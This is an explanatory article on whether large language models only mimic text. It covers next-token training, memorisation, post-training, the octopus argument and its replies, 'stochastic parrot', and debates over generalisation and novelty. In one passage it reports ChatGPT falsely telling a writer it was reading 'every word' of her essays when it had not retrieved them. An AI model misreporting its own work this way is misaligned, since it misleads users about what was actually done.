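# Do language models only mimic text, and what counts as new for them?

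## How a language model learns to predict text

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to estimate which word will come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Critics say that the models, however fluent, only rearrange patterns from text they have seen, without understanding their output or producing anything beyond their sources. The phrase "stochastic parrot", from 2021, expresses this view. Others reply that good enough prediction requires something like understanding, and that the models have already produced things nobody had written before.

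Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute over whether language models only mimic text to deep and often unacknowledged disagreements about language and cognition. The word "new" adds a separate difficulty. How models learn to predict text is less disputed, and the arguments on both sides eventually depend on it.

### Tokens, probabilities and the training objective

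A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens roughly match whole words, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Rare words are also split, into single letters if necessary, so a fixed list of tokens can spell any text.

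Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token on its list. After "So long and thanks for", a simplified example in the textbook has "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. The first stage of training consists of improving such numbers. The training program takes a passage, looks up which token actually comes next, and charges the model a penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the next word is "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it is "that", the penalty is 2.53. A model that had given the right token a probability of 1 would pay nothing. Training drives down the average penalty over a stretch of T tokens, which the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives in a form equivalent to

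$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. This is next-token prediction.

The model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on over 15 trillion tokens.

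The program writes by running the model in a loop. It picks one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and picks again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favors likely tokens; in the example above, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95. Developers rarely have the program take the most likely token every time, because the result is generic and repetitive, so the wording of most answers depends partly on chance. The loop doesn't search the training text; the model stores whatever it learned from that text in its weights.

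### A table and a network on the same nine words

Suppose the entire training text is "the cat sat, the cat ran, the dog sat". A very simple language model is a table that counts pairs of neighbouring words. This is an n-gram model with n = 2, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The model calculates the probability of one word following another by dividing the count of the pair by the count of its first word. "The" occurs three times and "cat" follows it twice, so "cat" gets 2/3 and "dog" gets 1/3. After "cat", "sat" and "ran" get 1/2 each. After "dog", "sat" gets 1 and "ran" gets 0.

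The table therefore gives "the dog ran" a probability of zero, the same as "the dog the". Engineers have long known about this problem. One fix is to add 1 to every count before dividing, which gives "ran" and "the" the same probability, 1/6, after "dog". Another is to fall back, for unseen pairs, on how common each word is by itself. This is worse, because "the" is three times as common as "ran", so "the dog the" comes out three times as likely as "the dog ran". Neither fix takes into account that a dog is a lot like a cat.

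*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) describes a model that gives each word a list of numbers (30, 60 or 100 in the experiments), which can be pictured as the word's position in a space. A neural network turns the positions of the preceding words into probabilities for the next word, and training adjusts the positions and the network together. The network's function is smooth, meaning that a small shift in position changes the output only slightly. If "dog" is near "cat", some of what the model has learned about which words follow "cat" also applies to "dog". In the paper's example, training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should make "A dog was running in a room" almost as likely, along with many similar sentences.

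A language model learns to place words close together when they appear in similar contexts. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) gives the example of "three groups", a pair that never appears in its tiny training text. Training has forced the network to place "three" near "four", and "groups" fits well after "four", so the network also gives "three groups" a reasonable probability.

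Nine words are little evidence that cats and dogs behave alike, even though both words follow "the" and come before "sat". But a network can learn the similarity from a larger text. In the extreme case, where the two words share one position, the nine words give the network three examples of an animal doing something, two of sitting and one of running.

| Next word after "dog" | Raw counts | Counts plus 1 | Network with "cat" and "dog" merged |
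|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| ran | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| the | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

A real network would put the two words near each other without merging them, and its figure for "ran" would depend on how near.

A larger text improves the table less than one would think, because the number of possible word sequences grows so fast with their length. Jurafsky and Martin built tables from the complete works of Shakespeare, which are 884,647 words long with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows some 844 million word pairs and about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> runs of four words, nearly all of which never occur in the works. The four-word table has only six continuations for "It cannot be", and one of the lines it generated, "It cannot be but so", appears word for word in *King John*. Tables of shorter runs do produce sentences Shakespeare never wrote, by what Bengio and colleagues describe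 as gluing together short overlapping pieces, but the sentences soon stop making sense.

Counting is still useful at scale. *Infini-gram* (2024) extended the method to sequences of any length in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, and combining those counts with neural models of up to 70 billion parameters significantly improved the models' predictions. The counts evidently contained some information about the text that the networks had not retained.

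Current models are far larger than the 2003 network and use a design called the transformer. Each token still starts as a list of numbers, now called an embedding, but the network revises that list layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens in the text. This mixing, called attention, lets the model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy", which a table of word pairs cannot do.

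### Memorisation and generalisation

The toy corpus also shows the difference between memorisation and generalisation. A model memorises when it stores particular passages or answers so that it can reproduce them, and it generalises when it succeeds on cases that were not in its training text. The memorising table does better on the training text, with an average penalty of 0.55 over the six predictions that follow an opening "the", against 0.64 for the merged network. On the new sentence "the dog ran", the network's average penalty is 1.10 and the table's is infinite.

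The objective doesn't rule out memorising. A network with enough parameters, trained for long enough on those nine words alone, would settle on the table's numbers, since they give the lowest penalty. Real models seem to move away from memorising because they lack the capacity to store all their training text.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store. They needed a test for memorisation other than whether a model can output a passage. If a training text includes the value of 2<sup>100</sup> and the model later gives it correctly, the model may have stored the digits or calculated them. So they compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of that kind of text, and count how many fewer bits are needed to describe the passage when the trained model is available as well. In the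 toy case, the table is the trained model and the merged network is the reference. The table gives "sat" after "dog" a probability of 1 and the network gives it 2/3, so the table has memorised log<sub>2</sub>(3/2), or about 0.6 bits, of "the dog sat".

Researchers measured how much small transformers can memorise by training them on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so anything retained must be memorised. Storage levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. When the researchers trained models on increasing amounts of real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, memorisation of individual samples fell and performance on unseen text improved. The capacity figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels instead of random strings and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

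A language model can memorise only a small amount compared with the size of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, if that figure holds for models of this size, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or around one part in two thousand. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model could not memorise all of it. But this limit applies to the total, and we can infer little from it about any given passage. Millière and Buckner point out that models do store some sequences word for word. These could easily include a famous paragraph or a popular exam question.

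### From text predictor to assistant

The stage described so far is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text, mostly web pages, with books, code and other curated sources added. Because the text covers so many subjects, the model has to get many different things right to lower its penalty. Predicting the word after "The square root of 4 is", for example, takes some arithmetic, or at least a memory of that sentence. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. When an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it continued with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a sensible guess about what might come next on a page of such requests.

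Post-training turns the base model into a model that answers requests. Developers first train it on many thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but it now applies only to the response. Then they show the model pairs of responses to the same request, in which a person or another model has preferred one response to the other, and adjust the weights to make the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a change of target, to a curated answer in the first step and a ranking of candidate answers in the second. The usual methods also include a term that keeps the model from drifting too far from the version that already wrote plausible language.

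Reinforcement learning departs further from the original objective. The model tries answers, something scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. The score can come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences, which is one common way to do the preference step. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check. For example, one textbook exercise is to work out how many cups of food Herman needs to feed the birds for three months, at half a cup every morning and afternoon. The answer is 90, and a program can reward any attempt that reaches it, so no one has to supply the working. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts this feedback on how useful or correct the model's own answer was with simple fine-tuning, which only shows the model examples of good answers. At this stage, the model's own text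 shapes its weights, but training can only reward an answer that the model has actually produced.

Current chatbots are no longer trained only to predict text, though they still write by assigning probabilities to tokens and picking one. After pretraining, those probabilities estimate how a piece of human writing would continue, and later training makes them also reflect which answers people preferred and which passed a check. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model pretrained on next-token prediction does nothing else and therefore cannot reason. They say this argument leaves out the later training and treats the training objective as a full account of what the system does. Their objection rebuts the argument but doesn't show that any model reasons.

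### New cases and leaked ones

Generalisation comes in degrees, because a new test case can still be very close to the training text. "The dog ran" is new to the toy corpus, but its words and word order are familiar. Researchers call a case out-of-distribution when it differs from the training text in a specified way. They specify the way because any new sentence differs from the training text somehow. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, the difference was the distance between subject and verb. Models trained only on text in which the two were adjacent still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. Much of the dispute over language models is about which differences they can handle, and how reliably.

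Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training text. If we add "the dog ran" to the toy corpus, the table gives "ran" after "dog" a probability of 1/2. It now passes the test it failed before, but only because the corpus contains the answer. The same can happen with MMLU, a widely used set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, because the questions are on the web and models train on web text. A high score may therefore overstate how well a model can answer questions that weren't in its training text.

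Checking for this requires the training data, which outsiders seldom have. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the training mix only in general terms, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. By contrast, *Olmo 3* (2025) released the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models, from the base model to one trained to reason step by step, so anyone can search the training data for a test question.

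## The view that models arrange words without understanding them

Both sides agree that language models write fluently. The critics' objection is that handling words well is different from knowing what the words are about, and that a program that learns only from text can acquire only the first. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller put this objection in its best-known form more than two years before ChatGPT, when the leading models were BERT and GPT-2. A system trained only on form, wrote Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, "has a priori no way to learn meaning". (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

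### The argument from form

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. A speaker uses a form to get something across, which they call a communicative intent, and the intent concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

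which is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand e is to work out i. The conventional meaning of the words, which stays the same from one use to the next, helps the listener do this, but it also has to connect to the world, for instance so that someone can check whether a sentence is true.

The argument then goes like this:

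1. To understand an expression is to recover something outside language that the speaker means by it.
2. A language model, in the strict sense of a system trained only to predict text, receives expressions without the things they are paired with.
3. Expressions alone don't contain enough information to learn the pairing.
4. So a language model can't learn to understand language, no matter how much text it receives.

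Bender and Koller support the claim about missing information with two imaginary tests. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub and must then give a program's output without ever having seen a program run. In the other, a model trains on English text and unlabelled photos and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests ridiculous. Nobody would expect a model to pass after such training, and they think this is because the training data lacks whatever connects words to dogs. They add that children don't learn language from form alone either, citing Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television but didn't pick up German from it.

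The conclusion is narrower than people often assume. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the argument doesn't support strong predictions about a model trained mostly, but not exclusively, to predict text. Bender and Koller agree that captioned photos and labels stating that one sentence follows from another both go beyond form. Today's chatbots have also learned from human ratings and checked answers, so they don't strictly count as trained on form alone. The argument still applies to base models, and a critic can still question how much human ratings teach a model about a subject such as dogs.

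### The octopus

Bender and Koller's main illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

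At first this works, because A and B mostly made small talk and O can produce new sentences of that kind. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build the catapult. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B often answered with praise, so O replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but according to Bender and Koller, only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning. Finally an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has no idea what A means, so A would discover the deception at this point if A survived the bear.

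They tried a similar plea on GPT-2. One continuation advised punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that a being who joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is. This objection affects the story more than the argument, since someone else could cut the cable and connect O to the conversation.

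A more serious problem is that the bear scene combines the claim that O doesn't understand words with the prediction that O can't reply usefully. A needs a useful message, and O could send one even if it couldn't recognise a stick. O has read only the chat of two islanders, while a language model has read survival advice. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people keep finding new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. O would have to do that if it looked up its replies in a table. But a network that treats similar words similarly can respond sensibly to messages it has never seen, so the prediction could fail even if O never learns what words like "coconut" mean.

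### How much of the world is in the text

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill doubt that text is so poor in information. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that people write using their concepts, so the text carries traces of how those concepts relate to each other. They compare recovering concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement. They treat whether training on text actually recovers the concepts as an empirical question, and they find the partial evidence so far promising. One study they cite found that a model trained on text had recovered much of the geometry of colour space, meaning which colours are close to which.

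*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) answers the octopus argument in a similar way, pointing out that researchers can map a language model's word representations onto a vision model's and retrieve the right visual concept. This is good evidence that text and images share a structure. But the mapping requires a vision model, which O doesn't have, so the result doesn't show that O could pick out a coconut.

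Some text also records the effects words have in the world. Bender and Koller concede that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer writes down what a program should return for a given input. They think a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This seems too strict, because a model trained to predict the next token is penalised whenever it gets the expected result wrong, whether or not anything in it identifies the passage as a test. Java text therefore contains some of the supposedly missing pairing between programs and their results, while text about coconuts contains only more words about them.

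A recent mathematical version of the objection concerns what a speaker means on a particular occasion. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, start from an identity in information theory:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

M is the intended meaning, U is the utterance and C is the context. The left side is how uncertain the meaning remains after reading the utterance. It is the sum of the uncertainty that remains even when the context is known and the uncertainty that only context can remove. Suppose a subtitle omits a pronoun, and "you" and "she" are equally likely given the other words, so the uncertainty is one bit. If seeing the scene would show which is meant, context supplies the whole bit, and a reader who has only the subtitle will be right half the time at best.

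Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which dropped the pronoun. Their theorem limits accuracy at recovering the pronoun from the utterance alone to about 93%. Six models of up to 14 billion parameters stayed below that limit and did little better than the 85% scored by a simple rule that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I".

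The theorem applies to any reader of an isolated utterance, however that reader learned the language. A person reading the subtitles one line at a time would face the same limit, and three of the six models were trained on images as well as text. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to think that learning from text in particular prevents understanding. A chatbot that can read the earlier conversation also has some of the context that the theorem assumes is missing.

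### Whether meaning requires contact with things

Other replies reject the argument's definition of understanding. Piantadosi and Hill note that "justice" has no object to point at, and that people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. They favor conceptual role theory, the view that a word gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. For example, a postage stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. We would still recognise a stamp by that role if it were made of clear glass.

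On this theory, O knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like, just as people once knew part of what "water" means without knowing its chemical composition. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, as one optional part of a word's role. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that whether models understand depends on the theory of meaning. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference from its sense, roughly the way it presents the thing, and a model might capture sense without reference. Experiments on models won't settle this part of the dispute, because it is about what to call understanding.

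In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen accept that reference matters but deny that speakers need contact with a thing to refer to it. In their example, Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says, falsely, that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, when in fact Gödel did. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. His word refers to Peano even though his only real belief about Peano fits Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in sand would say nothing about anyone. On their account, the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

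The words in a model's training text have such histories too, so a model's "Peano" might refer to Peano as Luke's does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense. They also note that Bender and Koller asked a slightly different question, which was whether a model can learn the link between words and things. A word can be linked to a thing even if the model has learned nothing about that link, so this reply gives more support to the claim that the model's words refer than to the claim that the model has learned what they refer to.

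Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning, and is true, when Claude outputs it, and that this requires no mind or intention in Claude. Critics of chatbots also need the outputs to have their ordinary meaning. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, it answered that it was reading "every word", though it had not retrieved them. That answer is false only if its words mean what they usually mean.

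It is also unclear how a sentence that nobody wrote gets its meaning if a model's words borrow theirs from human writers, as a photocopy's do. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine a program that takes a sentence about Shakespeare and swaps in another name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false but meaningful, because the name and the sentence structure come from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that much of what language models write gets its meaning in this way, without the models needing beliefs or intentions.

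Lederman and Mahowald find names that a model invents harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person. It described "Marion Starlight", recognisably Robespierre, who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Presumably no one had used that name for Robespierre before, so the reference can't come from the training text. It might come from the user who set the task, but Lederman and Mahowald answer that the name would seem to refer just as well if a random process had produced the same prompt. On some theories of mind, a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that, on those theories, such cases are evidence that models have intentions. They assumed that models can do this reliably and did not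 test it, so their argument shows only what reliable success would imply.

### Rooms, tables and a question about the Moon

The suspicion that a machine could use words without understanding them is older than language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following rules in books. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle argued that nothing in it does, even if its answers are perfect. Bender and Koller, by contrast, expect a sensitive enough test to reveal the machine's lack of understanding. The usual reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the books and still not understand Chinese.

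Ned Block, another philosopher, described a simpler machine in 1981. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would pass as human for a conversation of that length, yet hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it.

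No one could build Block's machine, because there are far too many conversations to store. A language model isn't a small version of it, since it can memorise only a tiny fraction of its training text. We know that Block's machine understands nothing because Block told us how it works. To conclude the same about a language model, we would have to know how it calculates its answers.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing, rather than asking about the Moon. The model continues with "Neil Armstrong" by the same procedure that gets "little star" from "Twinkle twinkle", where there is no fact about a star to know. On this view, a bare model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, and we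 don't say that an encyclopedia knows where Burundi is.

Readers took this to mean that models are just next-token predictors and so can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. His concern was when the word "belief" is appropriate. It applies most naturally to creatures that can go and check whether a pot is full of water and change what they say accordingly. A bare model can't do this. A system with a camera, a web browser or a robot body comes closer, and he thinks each addition lessens the need for caution in using the word. He also regrets writing that many intelligent tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as". The new wording avoids what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

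### A description that no output can contradict

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which is mostly about the costs and risks of ever larger models. In its best-known passage, they describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". The octopus argument was about what a model can learn, while this passage describes how it writes. The description fits the tables of Shakespeare's word sequences better than it fits a neural network, which doesn't keep a stock of sequences to stitch together.

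Bender restated her position in May 2026. She says the phrase is a description and not a hypothesis, so better models could not refute it. She calls anything new that a model produces a "remix". She allows that models trained on images as well as text may meet the definition of understanding, but only in a very thin way.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts the comparison of language models to parrots in part, since even advanced models have no firm tie to the truth. But it argues that the comparison no longer fits models that reason step by step, because they gain information from their own output and parrots don't.

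The description may mean only that a program trained on text picks tokens according to probabilities. That is true of every base model, and no output could count against it. It would still be true if the model proved a famous conjecture, so it gives no reason to expect the model to fail at any task. But "without any reference to meaning" could also mean that nothing in the model's calculations corresponds to what the words are about. Researchers can test that hypothesis by examining the inside of the model.

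The 2020 paper did take risks of this kind. Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 and said they would argue the same of "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. Two years later Piantadosi and Hill cited language models that solved complex quantitative problems. Bender and Koller also discussed programs that learn to translate using only separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They wrote that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggested that the lesson might instead be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

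That response is consistent, and Searle would make it too. Anyone who defines understanding by its link to the world can reasonably say that no performance in text can prove it. But the more performances a critic explains this way, the less we can predict about a model's abilities from its lack of understanding.

### Understanding and novelty

The claims "it doesn't understand" and "it can't produce anything new" don't imply each other, though people often infer the second from the first. A computer that multiplies two random thirty-digit numbers will almost certainly print a product that nobody has seen, but we don't credit it with understanding. A student can understand every step of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without ever adding anything to mathematics.

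Calling a model's output a "remix" blurs this distinction because it suggests that the output can't go beyond its sources. Every English novel rearranges the same twenty-six letters, so the word implies a limit only once someone specifies how large the borrowed pieces are and what the model can do in joining them. Researchers can measure how much a model copies. Bender and Koller never claimed that O could only copy, since in their example O writes new sentences before the catapult is mentioned. Someone who agrees with them that O doesn't know what a coconut is could still expect O to design a better catapult if the cable had carried enough talk about ropes, levers and throwing.

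## The view that models succeed only near their training material

Many critics accept that language models write new sentences and solve new problems, but think they do this well only when a case resembles something in their training material. As the resemblance fades, on this view, the models become unreliable. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard said in a March 2026 podcast, quoted in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, that when he tries to create something new, the model gives him a design for something that looks a bit similar on the surface. He added that pretended intelligence is as good as the real thing within the region where the pretence works.

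### A claim about distance

Interpolation is predicting within the range of the data, and extrapolation is predicting beyond it. If a shop has recorded its ice cream sales on days between 15 and 30 degrees, estimating sales at 22 degrees is interpolation and estimating them at 40 is extrapolation. For language models, Millière and Buckner define interpolation as prediction for inputs or tasks similar enough to training examples "under an appropriate notion of similarity". The sceptic they describe says models mostly succeed at interpolation and don't extrapolate reliably.

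The view that models succeed only near their training material can be tested only if researchers choose a measure of similarity before seeing the results. Otherwise a critic can decide that a problem was close to the training material whenever the model solves it, and distant whenever it fails. Researchers also have to compare equally hard problems, since unusual problems are often harder for people too. A testable version of the view is that, among such problems, a model's accuracy falls as the distance from its training material grows. If accuracy stayed level, the view would be wrong.

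Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, controlled for difficulty by varying simple problems without changing their structure. Models trained to reason did clearly better than other language models, but their results still fluctuated strongly between variations. So something besides difficulty affects whether the models succeed. These results would fully support the view only if the failures were concentrated in the variations furthest from the training text.

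### Rules that the examples leave open

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks fail on inputs far from their training data. In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he describes training small networks to return whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could handle some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones.

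Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so training pushed the last digit of the output towards 0, whatever the input. Gradient descent adjusts a connection in proportion to the signal passing through it, and the last input digit was always 0, so the connections from that digit never changed. A network trained this way will tend to answer 1010 (ten) when it receives 1011 (eleven).

The examples all end in 0, so they fit both the rule "copy every digit" and the rule "copy every digit but the last, then write 0". A person would choose the simpler rule, but the training penalty is the same for both. Marcus concludes that networks approximate a function near their examples without learning the abstract rule.

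In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's sentence "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". English speakers can form this past tense even though they have never met the verb. Marcus and Pinker argued in the 1990s that people use a rule for regular verbs and a memory based on similarity for irregular ones such as "sang". Marcus thinks AI needs the same combination, with neural networks for similarity and symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules, for everything else. A calculator is a symbolic program, and it multiplies large unfamiliar numbers as reliably as familiar ones.

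The 1998 experiment shows that a network can fail when some feature never varies in its training data. But few features stay constant across trillions of tokens. A language model's training text contains "-ed" after thousands of verbs, and the model can process an invented verb in pieces, so "outgorbacheved" may not be far from that text. To support his view, Marcus needs cases that are far from the training text. He thinks later research has found some, and in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* he welcomes an Apple study of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as amplifying his argument.

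In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that a program's success on familiar tasks doesn't show that it can learn well. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a program's developers can produce the same skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks relative to its experience and built-in knowledge, with more credit for tasks that require more generalisation. A fair test uses tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for, because developers who know what the test is like can train the system on similar tasks.

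Chollet's formal definition includes a measure of how far a system has to generalise:

$$\text{generalisation difficulty} = \frac{H(\text{solution}\mid\text{training solution})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

H is the length of the shortest program that produces something. The top line is how much more program must be written, given the shortest program that solves the training cases. The result is close to 0 if that program already solves the new task and close to 1 if it is no help. In Marcus's experiment, the shortest training solution is presumably "return the input", which also works for odd numbers. By this measure the odd numbers were very near the training cases, yet the network failed on them. The measure is also hard to use in practice because no general method can calculate H.

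Chollet's position has become more specific. In January 2025, in a remark reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that passing ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test he designed on these principles, shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" and more than memorised skill. Later that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". This criticism of pretraining leaves room for other methods. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to a single task, the defining theme of 2025. Chollet still thinks current models handle novel situations poorly, according to Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, published around the launch of ARC-AGI-3.

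### Passing on discoveries and making them

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell and their colleagues see large models as cultural technologies, like writing or print, which let people use what others have found out. A library can help a reader make a discovery without discovering anything itself. Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, still contrasted children with AI in July. The essay includes the folk tale of stone soup, in which strangers boil a stone and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. On the cultural-technology view, the villagers are the people who wrote the training text.

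Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, applies this view to mathematics. He accepts that a model's output can contain a novel and insightful mathematical idea, and thinks mathematicians should take communal pride in it. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster announced that solutions to a set of equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The next day, OpenAI announced a similar result from an internal model for a related set of equations. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Guillen takes this as support for his view.

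But almost every human proof depends on earlier ideas too. We can trace a result's sources to decide who deserves credit, but this doesn't show that the last contributor only repeated earlier ideas. Guillen's version also allows models to produce new ideas, so it sets no limit on what they can discover. To argue for a limit, its supporters would have to identify something that discoverers do and models can't.

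Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, does name something. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models lack abduction, the forming of new explanatory hypotheses. He takes the term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference by what they start from and what they conclude. A bag of beans illustrates them:

| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion |
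|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All beans in this bag are white; these beans are from this bag | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag; these beans are white | All beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All beans in this bag are white; these beans are white | These beans are from this bag |

Abduction in science can also produce a new rule. Zahavy's main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory had almost no errors to correct. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had no reason to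 rethink space and time. Einstein imagined that a man falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy thinks this step required simulating a physical experience, which a model trained on text can't do.

He concedes that a language model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and that one could plausibly notice that Newton's physics conflicted with the theory of electromagnetism. The second concession weakens his argument, because he also says that a conflict between theories, rather than anomalous data, motivated Einstein. A model that can detect such a conflict could work from it even when the data fit existing theories.

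Another problem with the argument about prediction errors is that a language model's training penalty measures how well it predicts text, so the penalty doesn't vanish even if Newton's laws fit the planets' motions. A trained model can also propose a hypothesis without any error signal. The argument then rests on the claim that the step requires physical imagination, but one physicist's history can't show that there is no other way to reach the idea.

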